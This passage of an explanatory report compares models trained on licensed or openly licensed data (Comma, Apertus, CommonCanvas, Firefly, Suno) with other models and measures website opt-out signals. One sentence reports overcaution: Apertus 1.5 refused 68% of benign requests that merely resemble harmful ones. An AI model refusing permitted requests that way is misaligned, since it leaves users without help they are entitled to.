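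Kandpal and colleagues knew of no other model trained on openly licensed text with as many parameters and training tokens as Comma. They therefore compared it with models trained on unlicensed text with a similar training budget, and added Qwen3 8B to show the effect of a far larger one. All scores are percentages. The two coding tests, HumanEval and MBPP, count a problem as solved if any of ten attempts works, which gives higher scores than the usual single attempt.

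| Test | Llama 1 | Comma 1T | OLMo Twin | Llama 2 | DeepSeek LLM | Comma 2T | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens (trillions) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 36 |
| ARC-Challenge | 44.5 | 52.8 | 45.2 | 48.5 | 49.5 | 45.8 | 57.2 |
| ARC-Easy | 67.9 | 68.4 | 67.5 | 69.5 | 67.7 | 71.8 | 74.5 |
| MMLU | 34.8 | 42.4 | 28.2 | 45.8 | 48.5 | 49.8 | 77.0 |
| BoolQ | 75.4 | 75.7 | 71.7 | 80.2 | 71.7 | 78.6 | 86.1 |
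| HellaSwag | 76.2 | 62.6 | 73.4 | 76.2 | 74.1 | 64.4 | 77.0 |
| OpenBookQA | 51.2 | 47.0 | 48.0 | 48.4 | 52.0 | 46.2 | 50.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.8 | 59.4 | 61.8 | 62.8 | 66.6 | 64.0 | 66.4 |
| PIQA | 77.2 | 70.8 | 77.9 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 72.5 | 78.2 |
| SocialIQA | 50.3 | 50.8 | 48.5 | 50.8 | 51.6 | 52.3 | 55.0 |
| HumanEval | 19.9 | 36.5 | 18.2 | 26.1 | 43.1 | 44.2 | 94.5 |
| MBPP | 27.9 | 35.5 | 27.5 | 28.5 | 43.8 | 41.5 | 67.5 |
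| Average | 53.4 | 54.7 | 51.6 | 55.8 | 58.8 | 57.4 | 71.3 |
| Average without coding | 59.9 | 58.9 | 58.0 | 62.1 | 62.2 | 60.6 | 69.1 |

On average, the Comma models beat the Llama models with the same training budget, but only because of their coding scores. On the other nine tests, Comma 1T trails Llama 1 by 1.0 points and Comma 2T trails Llama 2 by 1.5. The Comma models are weakest on HellaSwag and PIQA, the same everyday-knowledge tests on which models trained on open text did badly in the controlled experiments.

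Differences this small mean little. When Kandpal and colleagues repeated the 1-trillion-token run with other settings, the average scores stayed within 0.3 points of each other, but scores on ARC-Challenge varied by up to 5.6 points. Their final model is an average of ten versions saved near the end of training, and the averaging alone added 1.1 points. It is fair to call Comma roughly equal to the first two generations of Llama at this size.

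However, matching those models was easier in 2025 than in 2023, because methods of choosing training text had improved. In 2024 the DataComp-LM project, which built the DCLM web corpus, reported 64% on MMLU for a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2.6 trillion tokens. Comma 2T scored 50% with slightly less training compute. The test set-ups may differ a little, but not enough to explain a 14-point gap. Comma therefore shows that open text can produce a model as good as those of 2023, and its result is consistent with the finding from controlled experiments that good web text now produces a better one.

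### Apertus and the opt-out rule

Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, lead the Apertus project with the national supercomputing centre. The team applies opt-outs retroactively but doesn't ask anyone's permission first. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes version 1.5, which continues the training of version 1.0. For most of that training, two filtered web collections supplied 68% of the text-only data. The team checked the datasets' licences, but for web text these cover only the collections, not the individual texts in them.

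A natural comparison for the 8-billion-parameter version is Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained on about as many tokens as Apertus 1.0. These are average scores, in percent, before post-training.

| Group of tests | Apertus 1.0 8B | Apertus 1.5 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General language understanding | 66.9 | 66.6 | 68.6 | 69.6 |
| Factual knowledge | 43.8 | 43.5 | 42.1 | 60.1 |
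| Reasoning, maths and code | 34.0 | 53.1 | 45.5 | 71.9 |
| Multilingual | 50.3 | 49.5 | 47.5 | 48.3 |

Apertus 1.0 was close to Llama in everything except reasoning, maths and code, where it trailed by 11.5 points. Version 1.5 more than closed that gap under the same opt-out rule, after the team added much more maths and code, so the rule can't have caused the gap. But some of the added text came from AI models, so the improvement didn't come only from sites that allow crawling.

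The next table shows some results for the finished assistants with the optional "thinking" mode switched off. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and Global-MMLU covers many languages. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions with four options each, and MATH-500 contains competition math problems.

| Test | Apertus 1.5 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Apertus 1.5 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 4 31B |
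|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 70.5 | 72.4 | 83.7 | 76.5 | 87.6 | 90.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 48.8 | 48.4 | 76.0 | 56.4 | 71.1 | 84.8 |
| GPQA | 27.2 | 26.6 | 57.6 | 32.1 | 58.5 | 72.1 |
| IF-Eval | 87.1 | 75.0 | 84.3 | 87.8 | 90.2 | 90.9 |
| MATH-500 | 51.2 | 47.6 | 87.2 | 64.0 | 75.0 | 96.4 |
| HumanEval | 68.8 | 65.1 | 88.3 | 70.3 | 85.0 | 92.0 |
| Global-MMLU | 59.4 | 56.9 | 74.6 | 66.5 | 77.7 | 84.7 |

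The small Apertus model beats Llama 3.1 8B on 14 of the 19 tests but beats Qwen3.5 9B on only four, three of which measure instruction following. The large Apertus model does worse against its peers, trailing Llama 3.3 70B on 17 of the 19 tests and losing by a wide margin to Google's Gemma 4, which has fewer than half as many parameters.

### Where the fine-tuning data came from

Much of Apertus 1.5's usefulness as an assistant comes from other companies' models. Xu and colleagues used Kimi-K2.6, Qwen3.6, Gemma 4 and MiniMax-M2.7 to generate worked reasoning for maths problems and instructions. Other models, including one from OpenAI, generated examples of following instructions. To teach the 70B model which answers people prefer, the team collected responses from 24 models and used a Qwen model to score them.

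These models are open-weight, so anyone can download them. Like synthetic pretraining text, they may, despite the opt-out rule, pass on skills learned from pages whose owners objected.

The released models sometimes name another company as their developer, especially in less widely used languages. Xu and colleagues found no such statements in their post-training data and think the models may have learned this from AI-written text, either on the web or in the borrowed reasoning.

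### The first year of use

In *Swiss AI model Apertus one year on*, Ibrahim (2026) reported that Apertus had passed four million downloads by September 2026 and had found real-world uses, but that weaknesses on key tasks still limited its competitiveness. Downloads overstate the number of users because automated systems often download the same model repeatedly.

Users of version 1.0 complained mostly that its output broke down in long conversations, particularly when they switched languages. The developers had not tested for this, so they added an automatic check for repetitive output.

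The 70B version 1.5 model answered short factual questions correctly 23% of the time and falsely 60% of the time, slightly worse than its predecessor. Version 1.5's refusal rate on a set of requests that resemble harmful ones also rose from 3% to 68% during the later stages of post-training, although Xu and colleagues note that refusing some of them is reasonable.

### How many years behind

One way to estimate a model's lag is to find when the best models had similar scores. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, from March 2023, gives results for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT of November 2022. Five of its tests, including the reading comprehension test DROP, also appear in the Apertus evaluation.

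| Test | GPT-3.5 | Apertus 1.5 8B | Apertus 1.5 70B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 70.0 | 70.5 | 76.5 | 86.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 85.2 | 85.0 | 87.8 | 96.3 |
| GSM8K | 57.1 | 78.5 | 85.0 | 92.0 |
| HumanEval | 48.1 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 67.0 |
| DROP | 64.1 | 54.2 | 60.7 | 80.9 |

The 70B model beats GPT-3.5 (November 2022) on four of the five tests and trails GPT-4 (March 2023) on four. It was therefore about three and a half to four years behind the frontier when it came out in October 2026.

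How far Apertus lags behind the frontier depends on the test. With thinking mode on, the 70B model solves 28% of the problems in AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition. In September 2024, OpenAI reported 12% for GPT-4o and 74% for its new reasoning model, o1. By that measure, Apertus is only a little over two years behind, perhaps because methods for training models to reason spread quickly once other developers released worked examples. The lag is probably longer for tasks that require many steps and tools. Xu and colleagues didn't design version 1.5 for such tasks, and its thinking mode doesn't yet support tool use.

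Comma 2T scored 50% on MMLU, between GPT-3's 44% in 2020 and the 60% that DeepMind's Gopher scored in December 2021. It solved 44% of HumanEval problems within ten attempts, close to the 47% that OpenAI reported for Codex in July 2021. Comma was therefore about four years behind when it appeared in June 2025, and as of December 2026 it is about five and a half years behind. Talkie's developers described a GPT-3-level model as their next step, which suggests that talkie was about six or more years behind.

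These figures are rough because test formats differ between reports and newer training data contains far more exam-style material, which can raise scores on old tests without making a model correspondingly more useful. The lag behind open-weight models of the same size is shorter. Apertus 1.5 8B does somewhat better overall than Llama 3.1 8B, which came out two years and three months earlier.

### What accounts for the distance

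Compute explains much of Comma's gap with Qwen3. Qwen3 8B took about 21 times as much computation to train as Comma 2T, estimated as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Compute doesn't explain why Apertus 1.5 70B trails Llama 3.3 70B, because the models are the same size and Apertus was trained on slightly more tokens than Llama's roughly 15 trillion.

Some of that difference comes from engineering decisions. Xu and colleagues think the 70B model's learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, was probably too low from the start. They also halved the planned length of its continued training to free computers for their next model. They had to discard an early run of the 8B model because the learning rate was too high and the launch scripts had silently left out the best English web text, the maths and the code. Large companies make mistakes too, but can more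 easily afford to repeat a run.

OLMo 3.1 32B, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, is further evidence that method matters. It is as fully open as Apertus and has less than half the parameters of Apertus 70B, yet it scores higher on 12 of the 19 tests and ties on another. In thinking mode, the 32B OLMo model solves 80% of the AIME 2024 problems, almost three times as many as Apertus.

Post-training also makes a large difference. After the Apertus models had learned from example conversations, later stages of post-training raised the 8B model's average score on the developers' main test suite from 47% to 55% and the 70B model's from 52% to 61%. Comma had no post-training, so comparing it with a commercial assistant would exaggerate the effect of its training data.

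The remaining possible explanation for the gap is the restriction to permitted text. Its effect on Apertus is probably small, since the small model is competitive with Llama 3.1 8B and its training text was filtered under the same rule as the large model's. The excluded pages may still matter more to the 70B model. For Comma, controlled experiments suggest that the restriction does reduce performance, but nobody has measured the effect at 7 billion parameters.

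No released model isolates the capability lost by restricting training data. Llama 2 differs from Comma in its training recipe as well as its data, and talkie's twin was trained on text that is newer and cleaner than talkie's as well as less restricted. Apertus has no published twin whose training data includes the pages Apertus left out.

A proper test would need three models with the same size, settings and number of training tokens:

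- one trained on the best available open corpus
- one trained on the best available web corpus, with no permission rule
- one trained on unlicensed text chosen to match the open corpus in subject matter and quantity

The difference in performance between the open model and the unrestricted one would show how much capability is lost in total by requiring permission. The matched model would show how much of that loss comes from having less text on fewer subjects, which new licences could remedy. At 2 trillion tokens, the open model would have to repeat its text about four times, so the test would also cover the effects of scarce data. All three models would then need the same post-training on examples written by people, because model-generated examples could bring unlicensed data back in.

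A large public project would have enough compute for this. At the speed Xu and colleagues recorded for their 8B model, pretraining on 2 trillion tokens takes about 115,000 GPU-hours. Three such runs would use about 4% of the 9 million GPU-hours allocated during the Apertus 1.5 project.

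## Image, music and video generators built on licensed work

Web text belongs to millions of people, too many for a developer to ask, but images, video and music are easier to license in bulk because agencies and record labels control large catalogues. The stock agency Shutterstock offers more than one billion royalty-free images, videos, songs and other items. But stock agencies mostly sell other people's work, so a deal with an agency doesn't mean that each photographer agreed to AI training.

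These generators may also need less data than language models. A language model can't answer a question about an obscure fact unless the fact was in its training text. People judge an image generator mainly on whether the picture looks good and fits the request, and it can perhaps learn to make such pictures from a much smaller sample.

### The CommonCanvas experiment

The main open test of this idea dates from 2023. In *CommonCanvas*, Gokaslan, Cooper and colleagues (2024) trained image generators on Creative Commons photographs and compared them with Stable Diffusion 2, a popular model from late 2022. Its developers had trained it on part of LAION, a collection of billions of links to web images. All of these models are diffusion models, which learn from captioned images to turn random noise into a picture that matches a written prompt.

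The team started from a list of 100 million Creative Commons items on the photo site Flickr, downloaded the photographs again at high resolution and dropped those whose licences forbid adaptations. That left 67 million images. The team calls them all openly licensed, but only 26 million allow commercial use, which the Open Definition requires.

Fewer than a third of the photographs came with any text, often just a title or a web address, so the team captioned every image with BLIP-2, a model that describes pictures. Gokaslan and colleagues call this "telephoning", after the children's game in which a whispered message loses detail. BLIP-2 might caption a picture of Snoopy "a black and white cartoon dog with black ears", and a generator trained on that caption doesn't learn to connect the name with the drawing.

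BLIP-2 had itself learned from 400 million scraped images and their captions, and OpenCLIP, the component that interprets the user's prompt, had also learned from LAION. CommonCanvas therefore has the same consent problem as synthetic text. Gokaslan and colleagues reply that captions are usually too short for copyright to protect. That may well settle the legal point about captions, but it doesn't address whether the people behind LAION's images agreed.

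To find out how many images a model needs, Gokaslan and colleagues first trained the Stable Diffusion 2 design on random subsets of LAION. On automatic measures, which compare generated pictures statistically with real ones, 10 million images worked about as well as 1.1 billion. Quality fell only when they cut the set to 1 million. But these measures are crude. They also suspected that the network was too small to benefit from more data, so a larger model might need more than 10 million images.

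They then showed people a prompt with two pictures, one from Stable Diffusion 2 and one from a CommonCanvas model, and asked which was better. Equally good models would each win half the time.

| CommonCanvas model | Network | Training images | Preferred to Stable Diffusion 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, commercial | Same design as Stable Diffusion 2 | 26 million | 37% |
| Small, non-commercial | Same design as Stable Diffusion 2 | 67 million | 38% |
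| Large, non-commercial | About three times as large | 67 million | No significant difference |

The paper emphasises the last row, but that model had a much larger network and needed images whose licences don't allow commercial use. With networks of the same design, the licensed models performed clearly worse. Adding 41 million photographs improved the result by only one point, so a shortage of images probably wasn't the main reason.

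CommonCanvas was weak on faces, paintings and general photography when tested on images with captions from the web. Its training captions may be partly responsible. When the team trained a model on LAION images with BLIP-2's captions in place of the originals, its scores on those test sets fell too. CommonCanvas's training photographs were also about a decade old.

CommonCanvas models could still draw famous characters despite being trained on licensed photographs. When asked for Elsa from *Frozen*, a small CommonCanvas model drew someone unrecognisable, but the prompt "ice princess" could produce a close likeness. Other indirect prompts produced likenesses of Indiana Jones and Harry Potter. A likely source is photographs of costumes and toys, since a photographer can license the photograph but not the character in it. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*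 (Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay, 2026) cites earlier work in which other generative models reproduced copyrighted content without having been explicitly trained on it.

### Open models since CommonCanvas

Later projects have used stricter rules or larger networks. Open Future's *PD12M* (2024) describes a dataset of 12.4 million public-domain and CC0 images, again with synthetic captions. The images come from Wikimedia Commons, museums and other heritage organisations, and the nature site iNaturalist. If the CommonCanvas result on how many images are needed holds, the dataset is just about large enough to train a model of Stable Diffusion 2's size.

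In *oboro*, Mizutani, Matano and colleagues (2025) describe a Japanese model for anime studios, which they trained only on images that were in the public domain, under CC0 or explicitly permitted for training by the copyright holder. Japanese law allows training without permission under certain conditions, so they probably went further than the law required. Their reasons were partly commercial, because audiences might object to animation made with a model trained on unlicensed work. They expect each studio to train the model further on its own drawings.

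Even oboro uses some components that its team didn't train. Its text encoder was trained on the web corpus C4, and the component that turns the model's compressed images back into pixels comes from FLUX.1, whose training data is undisclosed. The claim to use "only copyright-cleared images" is therefore true of the network the team trained, but not necessarily of the whole system.

The largest open-weight example is Freepik's *F Lite*, a 10-billion-parameter model trained on 80 million images from the company's stock library. Freepik and its partner Fal.ai trained it on 64 processors over two months. They report that it gets anatomy wrong in complicated scenes, lacks fine texture in realistic pictures, renders lettering poorly and needs long prompts. They attribute these weaknesses to limited computing power and limited data, but didn't run experiments to separate the two effects.

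### Adobe Firefly and its contributors

Firefly, Adobe's family of generators, is the best-known commercial example. Adobe trained the first commercial version on images from Adobe Stock, its marketplace for photographs and illustrations, along with openly licensed work and work whose copyright had expired. Adobe now trains on stock video too.

Many Adobe Stock contributors had signed up to sell pictures before image generators existed. By the time Adobe (2023) announced a bonus for those whose work had trained Firefly, the first model was on sale. Adobe said that the existing contributor agreement already covered training. The agreement gives Adobe a licence, but someone who accepted it years earlier can hardly have meant to agree to a product that might compete with her own pictures. A photographer who joins today can find out about Firefly first, but she can't opt out of having the pictures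 she sells through Adobe Stock used for training.

Adobe has paid the bonus every September since 2023. The 2026 payment depends on how many of a contributor's items Adobe considered for training over twelve months and how often customers licensed those items. A picture that sells well earns more than one that doesn't, regardless of how much each contributed to Firefly. Adobe sets the amount at its discretion and won't say whether it will pay another bonus. It also lowered the minimum withdrawal from $25 to $1 for people who received the bonus, which suggests that some payments are very small.

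The second problem is that some of the uploaded images were AI-generated. In April 2024, Bloomberg reported that images made with Midjourney and other AI generators were part of Firefly's training data, about 5% of the total by Adobe's count. The uploaders could license these images to Adobe, but they couldn't consent on behalf of the artists whose work had trained Midjourney. Adobe accurately described its data as stock images, but few readers would have guessed that it included output from the systems Firefly was supposed to be an alternative to.

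The bonus Adobe (2024) announced that September still explicitly covered AI-generated items used for training, and the 2026 bonus does too. Contributors may also upload pictures made with Firefly itself.

### How licensed image models score today

The best independent evidence comes from blind votes. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* shows people two pictures made from the same prompt, without naming the models, and converts their choices into Elo scores, a rating system borrowed from chess. If one model leads another by *d* points, the usual formula predicts that it will win this share of their comparisons:

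1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A model with a 100-point lead over another beats it about 64% of the time. The table shows some of the 165 models listed in late September 2026, including three from Bria, an Israeli company that markets its models as trained only on licensed images.

| Model | Released | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst (OpenAI) | September 2026 | 1195 |
| Seedream 4.0 (ByteDance) | September 2025 | 1028 |
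| Bria's best model | October 2025 | 880 |
| Midjourney v6 | December 2023 | 874 |
| FIBO Lite (Bria) | November 2025 | 826 |
| Bria 3.2 | July 2025 | 704 |
| Stable Diffusion XL 1.0 | July 2023 | 677 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | December 2022 | 548 |

Bria's best model would win about 14% of comparisons with the current leader. At release, it would have won about 30% against Seedream 4.0, which was then a month old. Its score is level with Midjourney v6's, so it was a little under two years behind when it came out. Bria improved by 176 points in three months, and its licences are unlikely to have changed that much in that time, so design and training methods must account for a large part of its score.

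The table also shows that the model CommonCanvas tried to match is now far behind the leader. Stable Diffusion 2.1, a slightly later version of that model, would win about 2% of comparisons with the leader.

The leaderboard has no entries for Adobe, Freepik or Getty Images. Getty, which criticised opt-outs in its evidence to the Lords, sells a generator trained on its own library. Adobe's Firefly may be better or worse than Bria's models, but its popularity with designers is poor evidence either way, because Adobe builds it into software they already use.

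### Licensed video

Moonvalley, a start-up that sells to film-makers, makes the strongest claims about video. Its model Marey came out in March 2025 and opened to the public that July. According to PetaPixel's *This AI Video Generator Was Not Trained on Stolen Data* (2025), some of the footage came from XTR, a documentary studio with the same founders as Asteria, Moonvalley's partner. VentureBeat reports that Moonvalley spent months arranging licences directly with creators. *Moonvalley releases a video generator it claims was trained on licensed content* (2025) instead describes intermediaries who handle the licensing and package videos into datasets for the company to buy. Both accounts may be true, but a film-maker whose work is licensed through an intermediary may know much less about how it is used. PetaPixel's *Moonvalley Releases Marey, an ‘Ethical’ AI Video Tool Built for Pro Filmmakers*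 (2025) points out that the problem with old contracts applies here too.

Moonvalley also plans to let creators have their work removed from its models, which is hard to do. Mizutani and colleagues note that removing particular images from a trained model often means retraining it from scratch, which is partly why they wanted a model that learns from little data.

The Israeli company Lightricks offers something closer to a public test of licensed training. It licensed high-definition video from Shutterstock, and its model LTXV-13B was trained on licensed Getty and Shutterstock data, according to AI News' *Open source AI video from Lightricks offers 4K sound and faster rendering*. A later model, LTX-2.3 Fast, was the best open-weight entry on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* in June 2026. It scored 976, against 1,211 for the two leaders, so it would win about one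 in five comparisons with either of them. It is unclear whether Lightricks followed the same data licensing rule for this model as for LTXV-13B. Marey isn't on that leaderboard, which covers only models that also generate sound.

### Suno and the record labels

The song generator Suno built its early models on unlicensed recordings, and it admitted in a September 2026 court filing that it had taken training audio from YouTube. Warner Music Group, one of the three major record companies, sued Suno and settled in November 2025. Under the settlement, Suno agreed to retire its existing models (Constantin, 2026, *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue*). Universal and Warner also settled with Suno's rival Udio in late 2025 and agreed to license music to it.

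Suno released its replacement, v6, on 9 September 2026. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026) quotes Suno's product chief, Jack Brody, as saying the company trained v6 from scratch.

 

Brody said that Suno trained v6 on music licensed from Warner, BMG and Believe and on user data, but used nothing from Universal or Sony, which are still suing the company. The user data consists of preferences, not uploaded songs. Suno makes two versions of each song and records which one the user prefers.

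According to ArtistDirect's *Suno Launches v6 AI Music Models with Warner, BMG, and Believe Partnerships* (2026), Warner chose specific recordings, BMG provided recordings and songwriting rights, and Believe added work by independent artists and labels. Suno signed with Believe only a day before launching v6, so any Believe music in the model must have reached Suno before the deal became public.

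The labels receive part of Suno's revenue and decide how much to pass on to artists, according to ArtistDirect's *Suno Launches v6 AI Music Models with Licensed Catalogs* (2026). Neither the financial terms nor the names of consenting artists are public. KSL's *Suno releases new AI music models in partnership with Warner Music, BMG* refers to "participating artists", but the opt-in Suno has described for individual artists concerns future products. A singer whose label owns her recordings may therefore be in much the same position as an Adobe Stock photographer.

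In early November 2026, v6 scored highest for quality on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Music-Vocal v1.1*, a blind test of songs with vocals.

| Model | Elo |
|---|---|
| Suno v6 | 1144 |
| Suno v6-mini | 1132 |
| Mureka V9.5 | 1102 |
| Mureka V9 | 1063 |
| Lyria 3.5 (Google) | 1051 |
| Eleven Music v2.5 (ElevenLabs) | 1016 |

Sacra's *Licensed Catalogs Versus Suno* reports that ElevenLabs also trains only on licensed catalogues. Suno v6 would still beat ElevenLabs' model about two times in three, so licensing alone doesn't determine the result.

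There is no sign that Suno became less competitive by giving up its old data. On Artificial Analysis' *Instrumental Leaderboard* in September 2026, the older Suno V5.5 was level with Mureka V9, whereas v6 leads Mureka V9 by 81 points on the vocal test. The two tests cover different kinds of music, so this is only a rough before-and-after comparison. Suno also kept what it learned from running its earlier service. At least some of the listener preferences that helped train v6 must have come from people hearing songs by models built on unlicensed recordings.

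### Whether the gap is smaller than in text

In music, the gap between the best licensed and unlicensed models seems to have disappeared, although v6 might have been even better with Universal's and Sony's recordings. In images, Bria was almost two years behind at release, about half the lag of the text models Comma and Apertus. These lags are only roughly comparable, because image rankings depend on which pictures voters find attractive, while text benchmarks measure knowledge and reasoning. Still, the evidence suggests that the gap is smaller in images and music than in text, though there is too little evidence to judge video.

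Vendors' claims about quality deserve little weight without a blind test. Moonvalley's chief executive said at Marey's public launch that it was proving that "the most powerful AI comes from partnership with creators", but no independent score supports him. Claims about where data came from are more credible when a party with opposing interests can enforce them, as Warner can with Suno. Even then, "licensed" may mean only that a company held the rights, and a truthful description can omit a lot, as Firefly's did. Outside certification, such as Fairly Trained's, can help check where data came from, but it doesn't measure how much capability a developer gave up by using that data.

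Measuring what a generator loses without unlicensed work requires training the same generator with and without it, and no vendor has published such a comparison. Suno came closest to having both models, but it retired its older ones the day it launched v6.

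## Measurements of opt-out signals on the web

There are too many website owners for a developer to negotiate deals like Suno's with all of them, so a developer who wants to respect their wishes has to rely on machine-readable signals. Whether an opt-out rule is fair depends partly on who sets these signals and on whether a missing signal indicates anything about the owner's wishes.

### How a site opts out

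Most opt-outs are in robots.txt, a text file at a fixed address on each site. This one closes a whole site to OpenAI's training crawler and to Common Crawl's:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /
```

The first two lines name the crawlers, and the slash in the third stands for every page. An owner can also block only some folders, or replace the names with an asterisk to apply the rule to all crawlers, including those of search engines.

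The robots.txt format dates from 1994. It lets site owners specify which crawlers may fetch a page, but not what they may do with it afterwards, so an owner who objects to AI training has to name every crawler that collects training data and update the list when a new one appears. In *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024) used a list of 24 names connected with AI, some of which don't belong to a crawler. Google uses the same crawler for search and AI, so an owner who wants a site to appear in search results but not in training data has to block a special name, Google-Extended.

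Website owners can easily block the wrong crawler names. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) found that 4.5% of websites blocked "anthropic-ai" or "Claude-Web", names that Anthropic said were not its own, but did not block its actual crawler, ClaudeBot.

Newer signals let site owners permit or refuse a use of their content instead of a particular crawler. Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, introduced Content Signals in 2025. An owner adds a line such as `Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no` to robots.txt, which permits search and refuses training, whoever runs the crawler. The TDM (text and data mining) Reservation Protocol lets a site put its refusal in a separate file, in the headers sent with a page or in the page's code. The art site DeviantArt proposed a simpler "noai" tag for the page's code. Neither is widely used. Liu and colleagues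 found the noai tag on only 17 of the 10,000 most popular sites in October 2024.

A site can also refuse in its terms of service, which can express much subtler wishes but are hard for a crawler to interpret. Longpre and colleagues found that terms of service restricted 43% to 53% of the text in three large web corpora, while robots.txt restricted only 5% to 7%. They counted general bans on crawling as well as bans on AI. They also note that most crawlers ignore terms of service. Developers who obey only robots.txt may therefore overlook objections to far more text than they remove.

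### Attempts to agree on a standard

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains many of the internet's technical standards, has been trying to define a common vocabulary for these preferences. It set up a working group in January 2025 that was supposed to finish by September. IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) reports that the final call for comments brought objections the organisers hadn't expected. An IETF summary of the group's next meeting describes it as "back to square one", with disputes over terms as basic as "search" and "AI output".

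By March 2026 the group had removed many of the contentious terms and was aiming to finish a minimal version by a new deadline of August 2026. The March draft by Keller and Thomson (2026), *AI Preference Vocabulary*, still carried a warning that its contents did not reflect consensus. IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* lists a companion draft on how to attach preferences to web pages as expired. Even a finished standard would rely on voluntary compliance, because the group is not designing any means of enforcement.

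Creative Commons, the non-profit behind the CC licences, proposed "CC signals" in June 2025. Unlike the other signals, which can only be used to allow or refuse machine use, these would let the holder of a collection of works permit it on conditions, such as giving credit or contributing to the collection's upkeep.

### How common opt-outs are

The measured share of sites that opt out depends heavily on which sites researchers count. Longpre and colleagues audited the domains behind three AI training corpora in April 2024. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, looked at the most visited sites in the world. Marcin Lawenda, in *Who sets the consent signal?*, crawled every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain that Common Crawl had recently recorded, and reached 3.4 million sites.

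| Sites | Date | Opted out | What counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 domains with the most text in AI corpora | April 2024 | 26.5% | At least one listed crawler fully blocked | Longpre and colleagues |
| Random sample of domains in those corpora | April 2024 | 3.4% | The same | Longpre and colleagues |
| 1,000 most visited sites | August–September 2025 | 25.2% | GPTBot fully blocked | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
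| 1 million most visited sites | August–September 2025 | 10.6% | GPTBot fully blocked | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
| Listed sites in five countries | October 2026 | 0.70% to 3.82% | Any of several opt-out signals | Lawenda |

In Lawenda's data, sites on a list of the world's most popular domains were 3.6 to 13 times as likely to opt out as other sites in the same country.

News publishers opt out most often. Lawenda cites a survey in which 48% of the top news sites in ten countries blocked OpenAI's crawlers by the end of 2023. He also cites a comparison in which 60% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file blocked at least one AI crawler, but only 9% of misinformation sites did. Liu and colleagues found popular misinformation sites that explicitly allowed GPTBot. A developer that honours opt-outs therefore loses a larger share of reliable reporting than of unreliable reporting, unless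 it also filters for quality.

Sites also withdraw their objections, sometimes because they have licensed their content. Liu and colleagues counted 484 popular sites that removed restrictions on GPTBot between August 2023 and October 2024. Many belonged to publishers that had signed licensing deals with OpenAI, such as Condé Nast. These publishers can still block other companies' crawlers. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a system of paid access, cites Cloudflare data in which GPTBot is both the AI crawler most often blocked and the one most often explicitly allowed.

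Lawenda's figures are probably too low, because he took his lists of domains from Common Crawl. Its crawler obeys robots.txt, so sites that block it rarely appear in its records. To measure the error, he drew 10,000 domains at random from the complete Slovak registry. Of the sites he could reach, 4.30% opted out, compared with 2.94% on the Common Crawl list, which therefore understated the rate by about a third.

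Surveys of robots.txt also miss sites whose servers recognise a crawler by the name it gives and return an error page. In October 2024, Liu and colleagues found that 14% of the 10,000 most popular sites did this to two crawler names associated with Anthropic. Only 2% of those sites also named them in robots.txt, so a researcher who read only those files would have counted nearly all the rest as not objecting to Anthropic.

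### Who sets the signals

Most site owners have never written a robots.txt file. The software or company that runs the site writes one for them. Lawenda could often identify the platform from the file, because every customer of a platform gets nearly the same one. He separated settings that are on by default from settings that an owner has to switch on.

| Platform | What it does | Share of its sites that opt out |
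|---|---|---|
| IdoSell, Polish online shops | Opts out by default | 95% |
| Shoptet, mainly Czech, Slovak and Hungarian shops | Opts out by default | 60% to 67% in those three countries |
| Cloudflare's managed robots.txt | Owner switches it on | 0.3% to 2.1% |
| Squarespace | Owner switches it on | 0.2% |

Differences between these platforms' customers may explain some of this wide gap, but they would have to be very large to explain all of it.

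Defaults set by platforms and hosting companies account for 78% of the opt-outs on the Czech list and 71% on the Slovak one, compared with 15% to 20% on the other three lists. Nearly all the Czech and Slovak default opt-outs come from Shoptet, which introduced its setting in August or September 2026. Archived files show the opt-out line appearing on 23 of 25 sampled shops within a few weeks. Without Shoptet's template, the Czech opt-out rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84%, assuming that none of those shops would have opted out some other way.

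The remaining opt-outs aren't all personal decisions either. Lawenda classed a file as individual if it matched no template and no other site's file, but 43% of these files appeared to be machine-generated. When he ignored trivial differences, such as the site's own name, only 0.23% to 0.44% of reachable sites had an opt-out in a file of their own.

Opt-out signals may reveal little about what people want. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 visual artists, most of them professionals, and 59% had never heard of robots.txt. After a short explanation, 75% of that group said they would probably use it to keep AI crawlers out. The team also examined 1,182 artists' websites. More than three-quarters were on eight hosting services, and only one of these, the paid version of Wix, let customers edit robots.txt directly. None of the artists using paid Wix had edited the file. Squarespace offered a single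 button for opting out of AI crawling, which 17% of its artists had pressed.

That is far more than the 0.2% of all Squarespace sites in Lawenda's data, so people who care about the issue use the switch more often. It is still far below the share who said they wanted to opt out. The survey recruited artists through their professional networks, and those most worried about AI may have been more likely to respond, but this probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

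### Delegated consent

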